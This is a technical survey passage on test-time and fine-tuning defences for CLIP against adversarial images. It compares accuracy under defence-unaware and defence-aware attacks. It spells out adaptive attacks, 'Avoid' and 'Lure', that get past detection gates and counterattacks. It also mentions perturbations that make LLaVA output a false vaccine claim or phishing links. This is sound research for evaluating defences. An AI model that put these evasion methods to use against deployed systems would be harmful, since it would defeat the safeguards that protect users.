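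The formula shows why CLIPure-Cos fails. Every update is a combination of the image embedding and the embedding $b$ of the text without a class name. After any number of steps, the score of class $k$ therefore has the form

$$p\,\cos(z,t_k)+q\,\cos(b,t_k)$$

apart from a common scale. The text without a class name is about equally similar to every class prompt, so the second term hardly affects the ranking. If $p$ is positive, the class that was ahead before purification usually stays ahead, whether or not it is right. Zhang and colleagues give a related explanation. Their very large steps swing the embedding back and forth, and after an even number of steps it ends up near where it began. That explains why clean accuracy survived (73.45%, against 73.48% for CLIP).

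### Hidden training inputs

TAPT needs training before it is used, although test-time defences are often described as training-free. Its starting prompts come from 100 epochs of adversarial training on labelled ImageNet images, so its ImageNet accuracy is not a zero-shot result. Its stored statistics need a second set of prompts, trained without attacks. Wang and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but this is true only of what happens at each query, since its preparation uses labels.

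This preparation is specific to one encoder. Kim and Um ran TAPT only on ViT-B/16, because TAPT's developers had published the necessary values only for that encoder. A defender with a different encoder would have to repeat the prompt training and recompute the statistics.

Users don't need to train CLIPure-Diff, but it depends on a large generative network pretrained on CLIP embeddings. CLIPure-Diff took 28 times as long to run as CLIP.

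R-TPT comes closest to the description. It needs only CLIP and a program that makes the views, and it took its learning rate and number of views from earlier work. On UCF101, its robust accuracy was 41.0%, against 39.4% for a text prompt trained adversarially on four labelled images per class. Training that prompt took 208 seconds, about as long as R-TPT needs for 360 images, not counting the time to fine-tune the TeCoA encoder on which the prompt relied.

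ATAC has no trained parts either, but it is sensitive to its threshold, which is set at 0.85. At 0.7 or below, it corrects so many clean images that clean accuracy collapses. *ATAC* presents 0.85 as the best balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images, based on trials with its own test datasets. Choosing a threshold takes far less preparation than TAPT requires, though a user with very different images would have to check it again.

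### Why views can raise clean accuracy

Some of these methods classify clean images better than CLIP. Kim and Um measured accuracy across ImageNet and four of its variants at 50.6% for CLIP, 53.8% for R-TPT and 54.5% for MTA. The largest gain was on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 30.4% with CLIP to 37.1% with R-TPT and 37.9% with MTA.

CLIP's prediction depends partly on how the image is cropped, and averaging over several crops cancels some of this variation. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, "cat" scores 0.02 higher than "dog" on average over all possible crops, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A single crop then gives the right answer about 69% of the time. The average of nine independent crops has a standard deviation of 0.013 and gives the right answer about 93% of the time. Real crops overlap, so the gain is smaller. If "dog" scores higher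 on average, averaging makes the wrong answer more likely.

Bad views can easily cancel the benefit of averaging, because some crops miss the object and a plain average counts them as much as the others. In R-TPT's ablation, plain averaging lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. With reliability weights, accuracy instead rose by 0.6 points, and prompt tuning increased the gain to 2.9. TTE uses nine milder views, and its plain average was slightly more accurate than CLIP on clean images.

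The largest loss in clean accuracy is on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs. With ViT-B/16, a plain average over 64 views reduced clean accuracy from 42.2% to 28.2%, and R-TPT reduced it to 34.7%. On the other six datasets in the R-TPT table, R-TPT's clean accuracy was about 0.9 points higher than CLIP's on average, so its small overall loss is due to EuroSAT alone.

Some apparent gains come from a weaker baseline. In the ATAC tests, R-TPT reaches 61.75% on clean images from Stanford Cars, nearly ten points above CLIP's 52.02%. Sheng and colleagues measured 60.1% for CLIP and 63.1% for R-TPT with the same architecture, a gain of three points. The CLIP figures probably differ because the two sets of tests used different prompts or prepared the images differently.

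## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Most published figures for test-time defences come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence. FARE and TeCoA don't have this advantage, because the fine-tuned encoder is the whole defence and an attack that uses its weights already takes that defence into account.

Here $f$ is the underlying model and $F$ is the complete deployed system, including any test-time procedure. A defence-unaware attacker optimises the adversarial input against $f$ and then sends it to $F$, while a defence-aware attacker optimises it against $F$ itself.

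$$\delta_{\text{unaware}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad \delta_{\text{aware}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)$$

For a fine-tuned encoder used on its own, $f$ and $F$ are the same, and so are the two attacks. For a test-time defence they differ, and the unaware attack measures only whether images that fool $f$ also fool $F$. An optimal aware attack would raise the loss of $F$ at least as much as any unaware attack. PGD only approximates the optimum in both cases, so a badly designed aware attack can do less damage than an unaware one.

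A paper may call its evaluation "white-box" even when its attacks don't take the defence into account. Malik and colleagues call theirs a standard white-box evaluation because the attacker has CLIP's weights, but they compute every attack on undefended CLIP.

### Public weights, private procedure

Xing and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does to an image before classifying it. Malik and colleagues make the same assumption in an appendix on the scope of their attacks, and note that TTC, R-TPT and AOM share it. AOM (anchor-guided one-step linear movement) averages the embeddings of noisy copies of an image and moves the image's embedding towards that average or past it.

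There is a reasonable case for this assumption, since anyone can download CLIP, but a company needn't disclose what it does to an image before classifying it. The assumption fits best when an attacker makes images in bulk and posts them on the web, because the attacker doesn't know which systems will process them and may not mind if the attack fails on some. Schlarmann and colleagues worry about attackers of this kind, who might use altered images to make a model send its users to phishing sites.

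These defence procedures are rarely secret. Researchers publish them with their default settings and often their code, and there are few enough that an attacker could add up the losses for several of them and search for one image that defeats them all. An attacker who can query the system can also try many images and keep the ones that work.

An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can also use attacks other than ordinary PGD. Aiming at a chosen wrong class cut ATAC's robust accuracy by more than half. But even AutoAttack doesn't make up for not knowing the defence. *ATAC* reports that its defence still correctly classified 60.23% of images generated by running AutoAttack on undefended CLIP at 4/255, across six datasets.

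### The same advantage for FARE and TeCoA

If secrecy counts in favour of test-time defences, it should also count in favour of fine-tuning, because an operator could fine-tune CLIP in private and leave attackers with only the public version.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran this test on captioning. They perturbed COCO images by up to 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo and LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, then gave those images to the same two models with fine-tuned encoders. The table compares the resulting CIDEr scores with those under a direct attack, which uses the fine-tuned encoder's own weights.

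| Encoder | OpenFlamingo, clean | Attack made with CLIP | Direct attack | LLaVA, clean | Attack made with CLIP | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 115.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 21.2 | 98.4 | 105.7 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 79.1 | 85.5 | 19.5 | 109.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 66.9 | 69.9 | 21.6 | 88.3 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 74.1 | 79.9 | 22.8 | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

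Adversarial images that ruin captions produced with the original encoder don't noticeably harm those produced with the fine-tuned encoders. The fine-tuned encoders' caption scores are higher on these images than on clean ones, probably because the clean scores cover all the images and the attacked scores cover a sample of 500. Attacks aimed directly at the fine-tuned encoders reduce the clean score by 60% to 75%.

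The transferred images made against OpenFlamingo were strong enough to lower LLaVA's score with the original CLIP to 25.5. The two systems share that encoder but have different language models.

The attacker's knowledge also changes which encoder looks best. With LLaVA, FARE-2 beats FARE-4 by about ten points on the transferred images but trails it by about ten under direct attack. The transferred attack roughly reproduces the ranking on clean images, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that FARE-2's smaller training budget is better in every respect.

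Zero-shot classification uses the same encoder, so FARE-2 would probably score close to its clean average of 67.0% on images made to attack CLIP, rather than the 20.5% it scores under direct attack at 4/255. Malik and colleagues report that FARE averages 25.86% on attacked images from their eight datasets, compared with about 70% for TTC with their gate. FARE's average is so low that the attacks on it almost certainly used its own weights.

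An attacker who knows the defence can still fail. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as a false claim about vaccines, using the weights of the encoder it was running. They made 150 attempts per encoder, each with 10,000 APGD steps. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded, even at 2/255. At 4/255, five attempts succeeded against TeCoA-2, three against FARE-2 and none against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. The attack was much less successful with 500 steps, so a test can give the attacker full knowledge of a defence and still be too weak.

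### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD needs to know which way the loss slopes. Test-time procedures often spoil that information without removing the images that would fool the system.

Randomness in a defence can make the attacker's gradient less reliable. TTC draws new noise for every query, so a gradient computed with a single draw is partly fitted to noise that the deployed system won't use. Suppose the gradient for some pixel value averages 0.2 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, while the average of 40 draws gives it about 90% of the time. Averaging gradients in this way is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

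An attack's name doesn't prove that it targets the defence. Malik and colleagues include EOT-PGD in their tests, and the mean of clean and robust accuracy for TTC with their gate falls only from 71.4% to 70.4%. But they say their attacks target CLIP without a defence. Undefended CLIP always gives the same output for the same image, so EOT-PGD's averaging can't have given the attacker any information about the defence's noise.

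Gates cause a different problem because they make yes-or-no decisions. A small change to the image usually doesn't change the decision, so the gate's slope is zero except at the threshold, and the attacker can't use it to work out how to open or close the gate. Attackers usually get around this by replacing the gate with a smooth function during the attack, then using the real gate for the final test.

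Defences that run their own optimisation are harder to differentiate. TTC's output depends on a gradient of the encoder, so an exact attack has to differentiate that gradient, and each further counterattack step takes more memory and time. If the counterattack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as PGD does, the attacker also has to deal with the sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can approximate the counterattack's steps with a single step, or run the defence normally and ignore it when computing gradients. The second approach reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy under attack to 0.1%.

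Mistakes are easy to make even in a test meant to be defence-aware. A coding error made the attack behind CLIPure-Cos's original results blind to the defence, and readers could not have known this from the results.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues warned of this for conventional classifiers in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, published in 2022, three years before TTC. ("Adaptive" in that title describes defences that adjust to each input, whereas an adaptive attack adjusts to the defence.) Xing and colleagues cite the paper as showing that attacks designed for a particular test-time defence can circumvent it, and they list this among TTC's limitations.

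### Attacks designed for TTC and ATAC

Xing and colleagues describe how one might attack TTC but report no accuracy under the attack. The attacker maximises the loss of the image as it will be after the counterattack, $\varphi(x)$, and approximates the counterattack with a single step:

$$\varphi(x)\approx x+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\big\|\phi(x+\delta^0)-\phi(x)\big\|$$

Here $\delta^0$ is random noise and $\eta$ is the size of the step. They write that PGD on this objective may break the defence.

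*ATAC* tests both TTC and its own method against attackers who know the defence, using two strategies for each. "Avoid" tries to fool undefended CLIP while keeping the gate closed, so that the defence never acts. "Lure" opens the gate on purpose and looks for an image that the system gets wrong after the correction.

1. Start from a random point within 4/255 of the image.
2. Embed the image and its five rotated or mirrored views, and compute the mean drift and the agreement $\tau$ between the drifts.
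3. Replace the gate with the smooth function $g=1/(1+e^{-40(\tau-0.85)})$, which is 0.12 at $\tau=0.80$ and 0.88 at $\tau=0.90$.
4. For Lure, apply the correction multiplied by $g$, and take the loss of the corrected embedding plus $\tau$. For Avoid, take the loss of the uncorrected embedding minus $\tau$.
5. Move every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises this quantity, pull the change back to the budget, and repeat for ten steps in all.

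The attack on TTC has the same form but reverses the signs of $\tau$, because TTC counterattacks images whose $\tau$ is low. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at 4/255.

| Dataset | TTC, ordinary PGD | TTC, Avoid | TTC, Lure | ATAC, ordinary PGD | ATAC, Avoid | ATAC, Lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 86.27 | 11.25 | 5.83 |
| Caltech256 | 27.25 | 8.75 | 4.58 | 90.86 | 47.50 | 15.83 |
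| Oxford Pets | 24.64 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 87.46 | 45.83 | 10.83 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 18.33 | 4.17 |
| EuroSAT | 13.57 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 66.57 | 9.17 | 6.25 |
| DTD | 11.40 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 76.06 | 15.42 | 3.33 |
| **Average** | 16.46 | 2.43 | 1.11 | 79.67 | 24.58 | 7.71 |

The averages are recalculated from the rows, since most of the printed ones don't match them. (The paper gives 7.21% for ATAC under Lure, for example.)

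ATAC loses about nine tenths of its robust accuracy, and TTC loses more. *ATAC* fairly describes its remaining robustness as nontrivial, but the defence is no longer better than fine-tuning. In the same paper's tests, the retrained TeCoA and PMG-AFT encoders average 6.8% and 7.6% on these six datasets under direct PGD attacks at 4/255.

All the figures for Avoid and Lure are multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. If so, ATAC classified 111 of 1,440 images correctly under Lure, and TTC classified 16. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the figures for single datasets are based on few correctly classified images.

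The attack on TTC is crude. Its pseudocode uses only the sign of the counterattack's gradient, so automatic differentiation treats the counterattack as a fixed shift of the image and gives the attacker no information about how it responds to changes in the image. TTC still fails almost completely. The comparison with ordinary PGD is imperfect because the paper lists a counterattack budget of 2/255 for these tests, while its main results for TTC use 4/255.

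Avoid does less damage than Lure, especially to ATAC. *ATAC* attributes this to a conflict between Avoid's two aims. Raising the loss of undefended CLIP pushes the embedding away from the true class, which makes the views drift back in a common direction and opens the gate.

Lure may also benefit from the size of ATAC's correction, which magnifies any small drift the attacker can steer. For example, an attacker might leave the toy cat's embedding at (0.80, 0.60) but alter the image so that its views average (0.83, 0.55). Both points are still closer to "cat" than to "dog". ATAC then moves the embedding seven times that distance in the same direction, to (1.01, 0.25), which is closer to "dog". *ATAC* suggests a different reason, that Lure finds changes which rotating and mirroring the image don't undo. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

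The 7.71% is still an upper bound. The attack takes ten steps from one starting point and doesn't target a particular wrong class. Targeting one made even an attack that didn't account for the defence much more effective against ATAC. The pseudocode also adds the correction with the same apparently wrong sign as the main text. If the attack's code had that sign and the defence's code didn't, the attack was optimised against a different defence from the one tested, and the results would overstate ATAC's robustness.

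*ATAC* counts the time the attack takes as an advantage for the defence. The attack takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take just over a minute, which is unlikely to deter someone with one important image to alter.

### Getting past a better gate

Malik and colleagues give a second reason for leaving the defence out of the attack. Their gate adds strong noise only to detect attacks, and the defence behind it works on the original image. But a detector is an obvious target. If the embedding moves by less than 0.85 under the noise, the system classifies the image with undefended CLIP, which is almost always wrong about attacked images. An attacker could therefore maximise

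$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_n\big\|\phi(x+\delta+n)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|$$

where $f$ is CLIP without the defence, $n$ is the gate's noise and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about going undetected. Their tests don't include an attack of this kind.

An attack designed to evade the gate might not work well. The altered image would have to keep a stable embedding under the gate's noise, which goes up to 24/255, six times the attacker's budget of 4/255. The results for Avoid against ATAC are mixed, since evading ATAC's gate left 47.5% robust accuracy on Caltech256 but only 9.2% on EuroSAT.

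The attacker can also let the gate open and defeat the counterattack behind it, which left TTC with 1.11%. That test used TTC's weak-noise gate, but a better gate wouldn't strengthen the counterattack. An image is safe only if both attacks fail, so a gate that is hard to evade helps only as much as the defence behind it can withstand. The same applies to MAC and ReACT-CLIP, whose gates also decide how much to correct an image from how its embedding responds to noise or other small changes.

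### A check on published figures

Readers can spot some weak tests from the published numbers. The simplest sign is a robust accuracy higher than the clean accuracy on the same images, because an attacker with full knowledge of the system could bring it down to the clean figure by leaving the images unchanged.

If a system is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, the difference gives a minimum for how far the attack fell short. Suppose a system classifies 60% of the clean images correctly and 80% of the attacked ones. Then it must misclassify at least 20% of the images when they are clean but classify them correctly when they are attacked. The attacker would have done better to leave those images unchanged. The table applies this calculation to tests at 4/255.

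| Defence | Datasets | Clean | Attacked | Right only when attacked, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 13 | 60.20% | 80.94% | 20.7% |
| ATAC | Country211 | 16.45% | 65.55% | 49.1% |
| TTC without a gate | 8 | 21.3% | 70.9% | 49.6% |
| TTC with its own gate | 8 | 61.7% | 69.7% | 8.0% |
| AOM | 8 | 55.2% | 73.9% | 18.7% |
| AOM with the high-noise gate | 8 | 72.9% | 72.6% | – |

ATAC's accuracy under attack exceeds its clean accuracy on all 13 datasets. The most extreme case is Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Undefended CLIP classifies only 15.25% of the clean images correctly, so ATAC can't have reached its accuracy under attack by restoring CLIP's original predictions. It gets the correct answers from the trace that ordinary PGD leaves.

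AutoAttack also fails the check when it targets only undefended CLIP. On CIFAR-10, ATAC scored 85.18% on the images that AutoAttack produced at 4/255, higher than its 81.04% on clean images.

A defence can pass this check on average but fail it on a single dataset. Malik and colleagues combined R-TPT with TTC and their high-noise gate, and reached 74.08% on clean images and 72.23% on attacked ones, which passes. On EuroSAT alone, the same system scored 43.74% on clean images and 45.31% on attacked ones, which fails. A small excess may be due to chance if the defence uses random noise, because its results vary slightly between runs. TTC scored 52.85% on attacked PCAM images at 1/255 and 52.73% on clean ones, a difference too small to be meaningful. The check also requires the clean and attacked scores to come from the same images, so it doesn't apply to the transferred caption scores above.

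A second check is whether robust accuracy falls as the attacker's budget grows, since at a large enough budget it has to collapse. MAC and ReACT-CLIP fail this check, because they score higher at 4/255 than at 1/255. In one experiment, *ATAC* allows changes of up to 127.5/255. That is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, and no system could then get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right, since its ten classes are equally common. The ATAC defence scored 98.25%. The experiment was meant to show that stronger PGD leaves a clearer trace, and the paper doesn't claim robustness at this budget. But it shows that PGD on the undefended model can fall far short of the worst case, here by at least 88 points.

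Passing these checks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. In the main results of *ATAC*, TTC's robust accuracy is well below its clean accuracy on all six datasets later used for the adaptive attacks, yet Lure still reduced it to almost zero. AOM with the high-noise gate passes only because the gate leaves clean images alone; the attack is the same as before. Its clean and robust accuracies are also suspiciously close. They differ by only 0.3 points at 4/255, a budget at which FARE-4 loses nearly half of its clean accuracy under full-strength attack.

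Researchers could remove the worst of these distortions without running another attack by counting an image as robust only if the system classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. ATAC's robust accuracy on Country211 would then be at most 16.45%.

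## Adding a test-time defence to a fine-tuned encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and a test-time defence changes the query, so an operator can use both. The fine-tuned encoder replaces the original in a procedure such as TTC or R-TPT. Attacks cause fewer misclassifications with the fine-tuned encoder, and the test-time step is meant to correct some of those that remain. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker here has the fine-tuned weights but doesn't know about the test-time step.

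### TTC on three fine-tuned encoders

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned their own versions of FARE, TeCoA and PMG-AFT on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, then added TTC to them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 16 datasets, with an attack budget of 1/255. The last column gives the share of the gap between clean and robust accuracy that TTC closed.

| Encoder | Clean | Clean with TTC | Robust | Robust with TTC | Gap closed |
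|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.51 | 59.75 | 2.70 | 39.17 | 62% |
| FARE | 51.02 | 49.92 | 20.00 | 33.85 | 45% |
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 39.81 | 26.54 | 29.06 | 18% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 41.89 | 28.76 | 30.81 | 15% |

FARE gained nearly 14 points and the other two between 2 and 3. The last column shows that FARE's greater room to improve explains only part of the difference. Xing and colleagues point to how sensitive each encoder remains. TTC makes small changes to pixel values and relies on the encoder to respond to them. TeCoA and PMG-AFT have learned to ignore small changes, including those made by TTC, while FARE still responds to some extent.

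Fine-tuning also stops TTC's gate from working, because random noise barely moves a fine-tuned encoder's embeddings and TTC would therefore counterattack almost every image. Xing and colleagues instead compute the drift ratio $\tau$ with the original CLIP encoder and use the fine-tuned one only for the counterattack and classification. The operator has to keep both encoders in memory and run the original on every query.

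Borrowing the gate from the original CLIP may be a second reason for the small gains. An image that fools TeCoA may not be falsely stable under the original CLIP, in which case TTC adds only noise. The results on individual datasets fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, EuroSAT and PCAM, TTC on the original CLIP has the same clean accuracy as random noise, so the gate rarely opens on a clean image. TeCoA gained an average of 0.9 points on those five datasets and 3.1 on the other eleven. FARE gained about 14 points on both groups, perhaps because it stays closer to the original CLIP, so that images that fool it also tend to be falsely stable under the original CLIP. Counting how often the gate opened for each encoder would test this.

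### TTC does better on the original CLIP

When the attacker doesn't know about TTC, adding it to FARE gives lower accuracy than adding it to the original CLIP, by 5.3 points under attack and 9.8 points on clean images. FARE with TTC has the higher robust accuracy on only four of the 16 datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101 and EuroSAT), and it trails by 26 points on Food101. One likely reason that fine-tuning first hurts is that a test-time step mostly restores predictions the encoder gets right on clean images, and FARE's fine-tuning had already lowered clean accuracy by 10.5 points.

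Fine-tuning still helps if an attacker finds a way past the counterattack, because without TTC, FARE classifies 20.00% of attacked images correctly and the original CLIP 2.70%. This version of FARE is also weak, as it was fine-tuned on small images with a two-step attack. An encoder that kept more clean accuracy might narrow or close the gap.

### ET3: lowering the energy of an image

TTC's developers built it for the original CLIP. Mirza, D’Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, designed ET3 mainly for encoders that are already robust. It changes each image to lower its energy, which they define as

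$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$. For CLIP, the scores are the similarities between the image and the prompts. The energy is low when at least one class has a high score, so computing it requires a list of class names but no label.

1. Embed the incoming image and compare it with the prompt for every class on the list.
2. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixel values.
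3. Move the image a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the energy, and pull it back if it has strayed too far from the incoming image.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 once, then classify the result.

ET3 has no gate and no randomness, so every image goes through the same two steps. The direction of each step is

$$-\nabla_x E=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x f_k$$

where $p_k$ is the current probability of class $k$. ET3 thus raises all the scores at once, with most weight on the class that is already ahead. On an attacked image that class is wrong, and one might expect ET3 to make matters worse. If one class has practically all the probability, ET3 does nearly the same as Anti-adversary, which raises only the leading score and did poorly on the original CLIP.

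ET3 can recover the right answer if the true class's score is much more sensitive to pixel changes than the wrong class's. Suppose an attacked cat image scores 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", giving probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose also that the gradient of the "cat" score has length 10 and that of the "dog" score has length 1, at right angles to each other. Multiplied by the class probabilities, the gradients have lengths 2.7 for "cat" and 0.73 for "dog". A step of length 1 along their sum raises the "cat" score by about 9.6 and the "dog" score by 0.3, so the prediction changes to "cat". If both original gradients had length 10, the same size of step would raise "dog" by 9.4 and "cat" by only 3.5, and the prediction would remain "dog".

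Mirza and colleagues argue that the first case is usual for a robust model. The attacker lowered the true class's score by moving the image down a steep gradient, and ET3 moves it back up the same gradient.

### What the proof covers

The theorem for ET3 covers a two-class classifier whose scores change linearly with the pixel values throughout the region that ET3 may search. It guarantees the right answer after one step, for clean and attacked images alike, if the region is large enough and the true class's gradient is long enough compared with the other class's.

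The condition on the gradients is mild for an image that the model already classifies correctly but demanding for one that it doesn't. Write $g_y$ and $g_w$ for the gradients of the true and the wrong class, $m$ for the wrong class's lead and $\epsilon$ for the radius of the region. The theorem's conditions then combine into

$$\frac{\|g_y\|}{\|g_w\|}>e^{2m}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\|g_y\|}{\epsilon\|g_y\|-2m}$$

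The last factor is always greater than 1, so the true class's gradient must be more than 7.4 times as long as the other when the lead is 1, and more than 55 times as long when the lead is 2. The example above just meets the condition, since its ratio of 10 exceeds the 9.2 required at a radius of 1.

For CLIP, whether the condition can be met depends largely on the scale of the scores. In the toy cat example, "dog" leads by 0.16 in cosine similarity, which requires a ratio of only about 1.4. CLIP multiplies cosines by 100, which raises the lead to 16, and no realistic gradient would then satisfy the condition.

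The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ET3 may work even where the theorem doesn't apply. Mirza and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images, both clean and attacked. ET3 usually gave the right answer when the true class had the larger weighted gradient, and larger ratios between the weighted gradients tended to give the true class a wider lead. They also show that both assumptions hold with high probability for a small network that other researchers had built to be robust. For zero-shot classification with CLIP, the theorem gives a reason to expect improvement but no guarantee, and the evidence is experimental.

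### ET3 on robust encoders

The main test adds ET3 to the published ViT-L/14 versions of TeCoA and FARE. The table gives percentages averaged over ImageNet and 13 zero-shot datasets, at 4/255. Mirza and colleagues call the attack AutoAttack, but they ran only its APGD attacks, using two losses with 100 iterations each, on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Encoder | Clean | Clean with ET3 | Robust | Robust with ET3 |
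|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA-2 | 61.42 | 61.25 | 27.66 | 38.64 |
| FARE-2 | 67.57 | 67.42 | 20.39 | 31.75 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.69 | 56.09 | 32.85 | 40.93 |
| FARE-4 | 61.85 | 62.24 | 32.77 | 40.60 |

ET3 raised robust accuracy by 8 to 11 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Unlike TTC, it helped TeCoA about as much as it helped FARE. Some of TeCoA-2's gain means little, because it comes from PCAM, where accuracy rose from 17.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

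ET3 added less to encoders that had little robustness to begin with. On ViT-B/32 encoders trained with a budget of 4/255, it added 8.1 points to TeCoA and 7.3 to FARE. With a training budget of 1/255, TeCoA and FARE scored only 8.3% and 5.2% against the same attack, and ET3 added about 3 points to each.

ET3 limits the total length of its change (the square root of the summed squares) rather than the change to each pixel value. The limit is 5 for TeCoA and 4 for FARE. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by about 3.3 brightness levels. Mirza and colleagues tested the CIFAR images at their original 32 by 32, which has far fewer values, so the same length allows about 23 levels each. TeCoA-4's largest gain was on CIFAR-10, at 19.3 points. When Mirza and colleagues held ET3 to the attacker's limit of 4/255 per value, that gain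 fell to 14.2 points and the average gain fell from 8.1 to 6.6. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on letting ET3 change pixel values more than the attacker can.

The choice of class names matters more for clean accuracy. The results above use each dataset's own classes, but with a general list of about 21,000 names from ImageNet-21k, ET3 lowered FARE-4's average clean accuracy by 3.3 points and TeCoA-4's by 1.0. More than half of FARE-4's loss came from the two CIFAR datasets. Mirza and colleagues found that, with the long list, FARE often matched cats and dogs with "pet food", and ET3 then strengthened the features of the wrong class.

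They also compared several defences on one TeCoA encoder, a ViT-B/32, under 100-step PGD at 4/255. The averages below cover eight datasets.

| Added to TeCoA | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.4% | 12.3% |
| TTC | 32.2% | 13.9% |
| ET3 | 33.2% | 16.5% |
| Plain average over views | 29.0% | 19.4% |
| Plain average and ET3 | 30.1% | 22.3% |
| R-TPT | 30.7% | 21.4% |
| R-TPT and ET3 | 32.1% | 23.9% |

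Test-time defences can evidently be stacked on each other too, since ET3 added 2 to 3 points to methods that already average over views.

Mirza and colleagues tested ET3 with LLaVA and found that, like TTC, it did better with the original CLIP encoder than with a fine-tuned one. Under attack at 4/255, ET3 raised LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tasks from 1.0 to 38.8 with the original encoder and from 26.3 to 37.3 with FARE-4. The original encoder also scored nine points higher on clean images. Two ET3 steps added 7.7% to LLaVA's running time. The language model accounts for most of LLaVA's running time, so the relative increase would be much larger for a classifier that runs only the encoder.

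### What remains when the attacker knows

A defence-aware attack reverses this ranking. In a smaller LLaVA test with 200 images, this kind of attack lowered the original encoder's score with ET3 from 16.7 to 4.5. FARE-4 with ET3 fell only from 32.8 to 31.0, still above the 24.1 that FARE-4 scored alone. On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, a defence-aware attack reduced ET3's gain from 10.8 points to 2.7. Mirza and colleagues did not test a defence-aware attack on zero-shot classification.

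If the attacker only cancels the test-time step, the system keeps the fine-tuned encoder's own robust accuracy. But a step that alters the image can also help the attacker, as Lure showed with TTC. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 and ET3 may change it by up to another 4/255. The encoder then receives an image within 8/255 of the original, so any image it classifies correctly under every change of up to that size is safe, whatever the attacker knows. TeCoA-4's average robust accuracy is 32.9% at 4/255 but 12.3% at 8/255, so this argument guarantees at most about 12%.

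FARE's robustness to small perturbations guarantees almost nothing once TTC is added. The attacker can change each pixel by 1/255 and the counterattack can add another 4/255, but the FARE model that Xing and colleagues tested scored only 1.50% under attack at 4/255.

Losses may be much smaller than this worst case. Mirza and colleagues list two other test-time methods on the same ImageNet classifier. One lowered its worst-case accuracy from 34.96% to 34.68%, and the other raised it to 35.48%. An operator still has to measure the whole system under a defence-aware attack to know whether the added step has weakened the encoder.

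Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how many attackers know about TTC and how often they attack. If those who know about TTC can cancel its effect, Xing and colleagues' results imply that FARE with TTC has higher robust accuracy than TTC without fine-tuning once about a quarter of attackers know. Its clean accuracy is still ten points lower, so even if every attacker knew, it would classify more images correctly overall only if attacks made up more than a third of all queries. An operator might still choose it when attacks are rarer if errors caused by attackers do far more harm than ordinary ones.

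## What a fair comparison requires

The best-known head-to-head comparison of the two families is in Xing and colleagues' TTC paper. The table gives each defence's average accuracy (%) over 16 zero-shot datasets under a 10-step PGD attack. For the stronger attack, they fine-tuned the encoders again with a budget of 4/255 and raised TTC's steps from two to five, so each defence has two clean-accuracy figures.

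| Defence | Clean, set up for 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, set up for 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 2.70 | 61.51 | 0.09 |
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 26.54 | 35.57 | 10.03 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 28.76 | 37.58 | 10.70 |
| FARE | 51.02 | 20.00 | 46.17 | 3.67 |
| TTC | 59.75 | 39.17 | 55.99 | 20.63 |

These figures don't fairly compare TTC with fine-tuning, because the methods were tested against different attackers and the fine-tuned encoders are much weaker than the ones their developers trained. Taken at face value, the figures give little reason to fine-tune. TTC beats FARE by 8.7 points on clean images and by 19.2 points under attack at 1/255. At 4/255, its robust accuracy is almost twice that of PMG-AFT, the most robust of the fine-tuned encoders.

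### Two attackers in one table

The attacker in these tests has full knowledge of FARE but none of TTC. A full comparison would test each defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it and an attacker with none, as in the next table, which uses a budget of 1/255.

| Defence | Attack computed on public CLIP | Attack computed on the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | Probably close to its clean 51% | 20.00% |
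| TTC | 39.17% | Probably close to zero |

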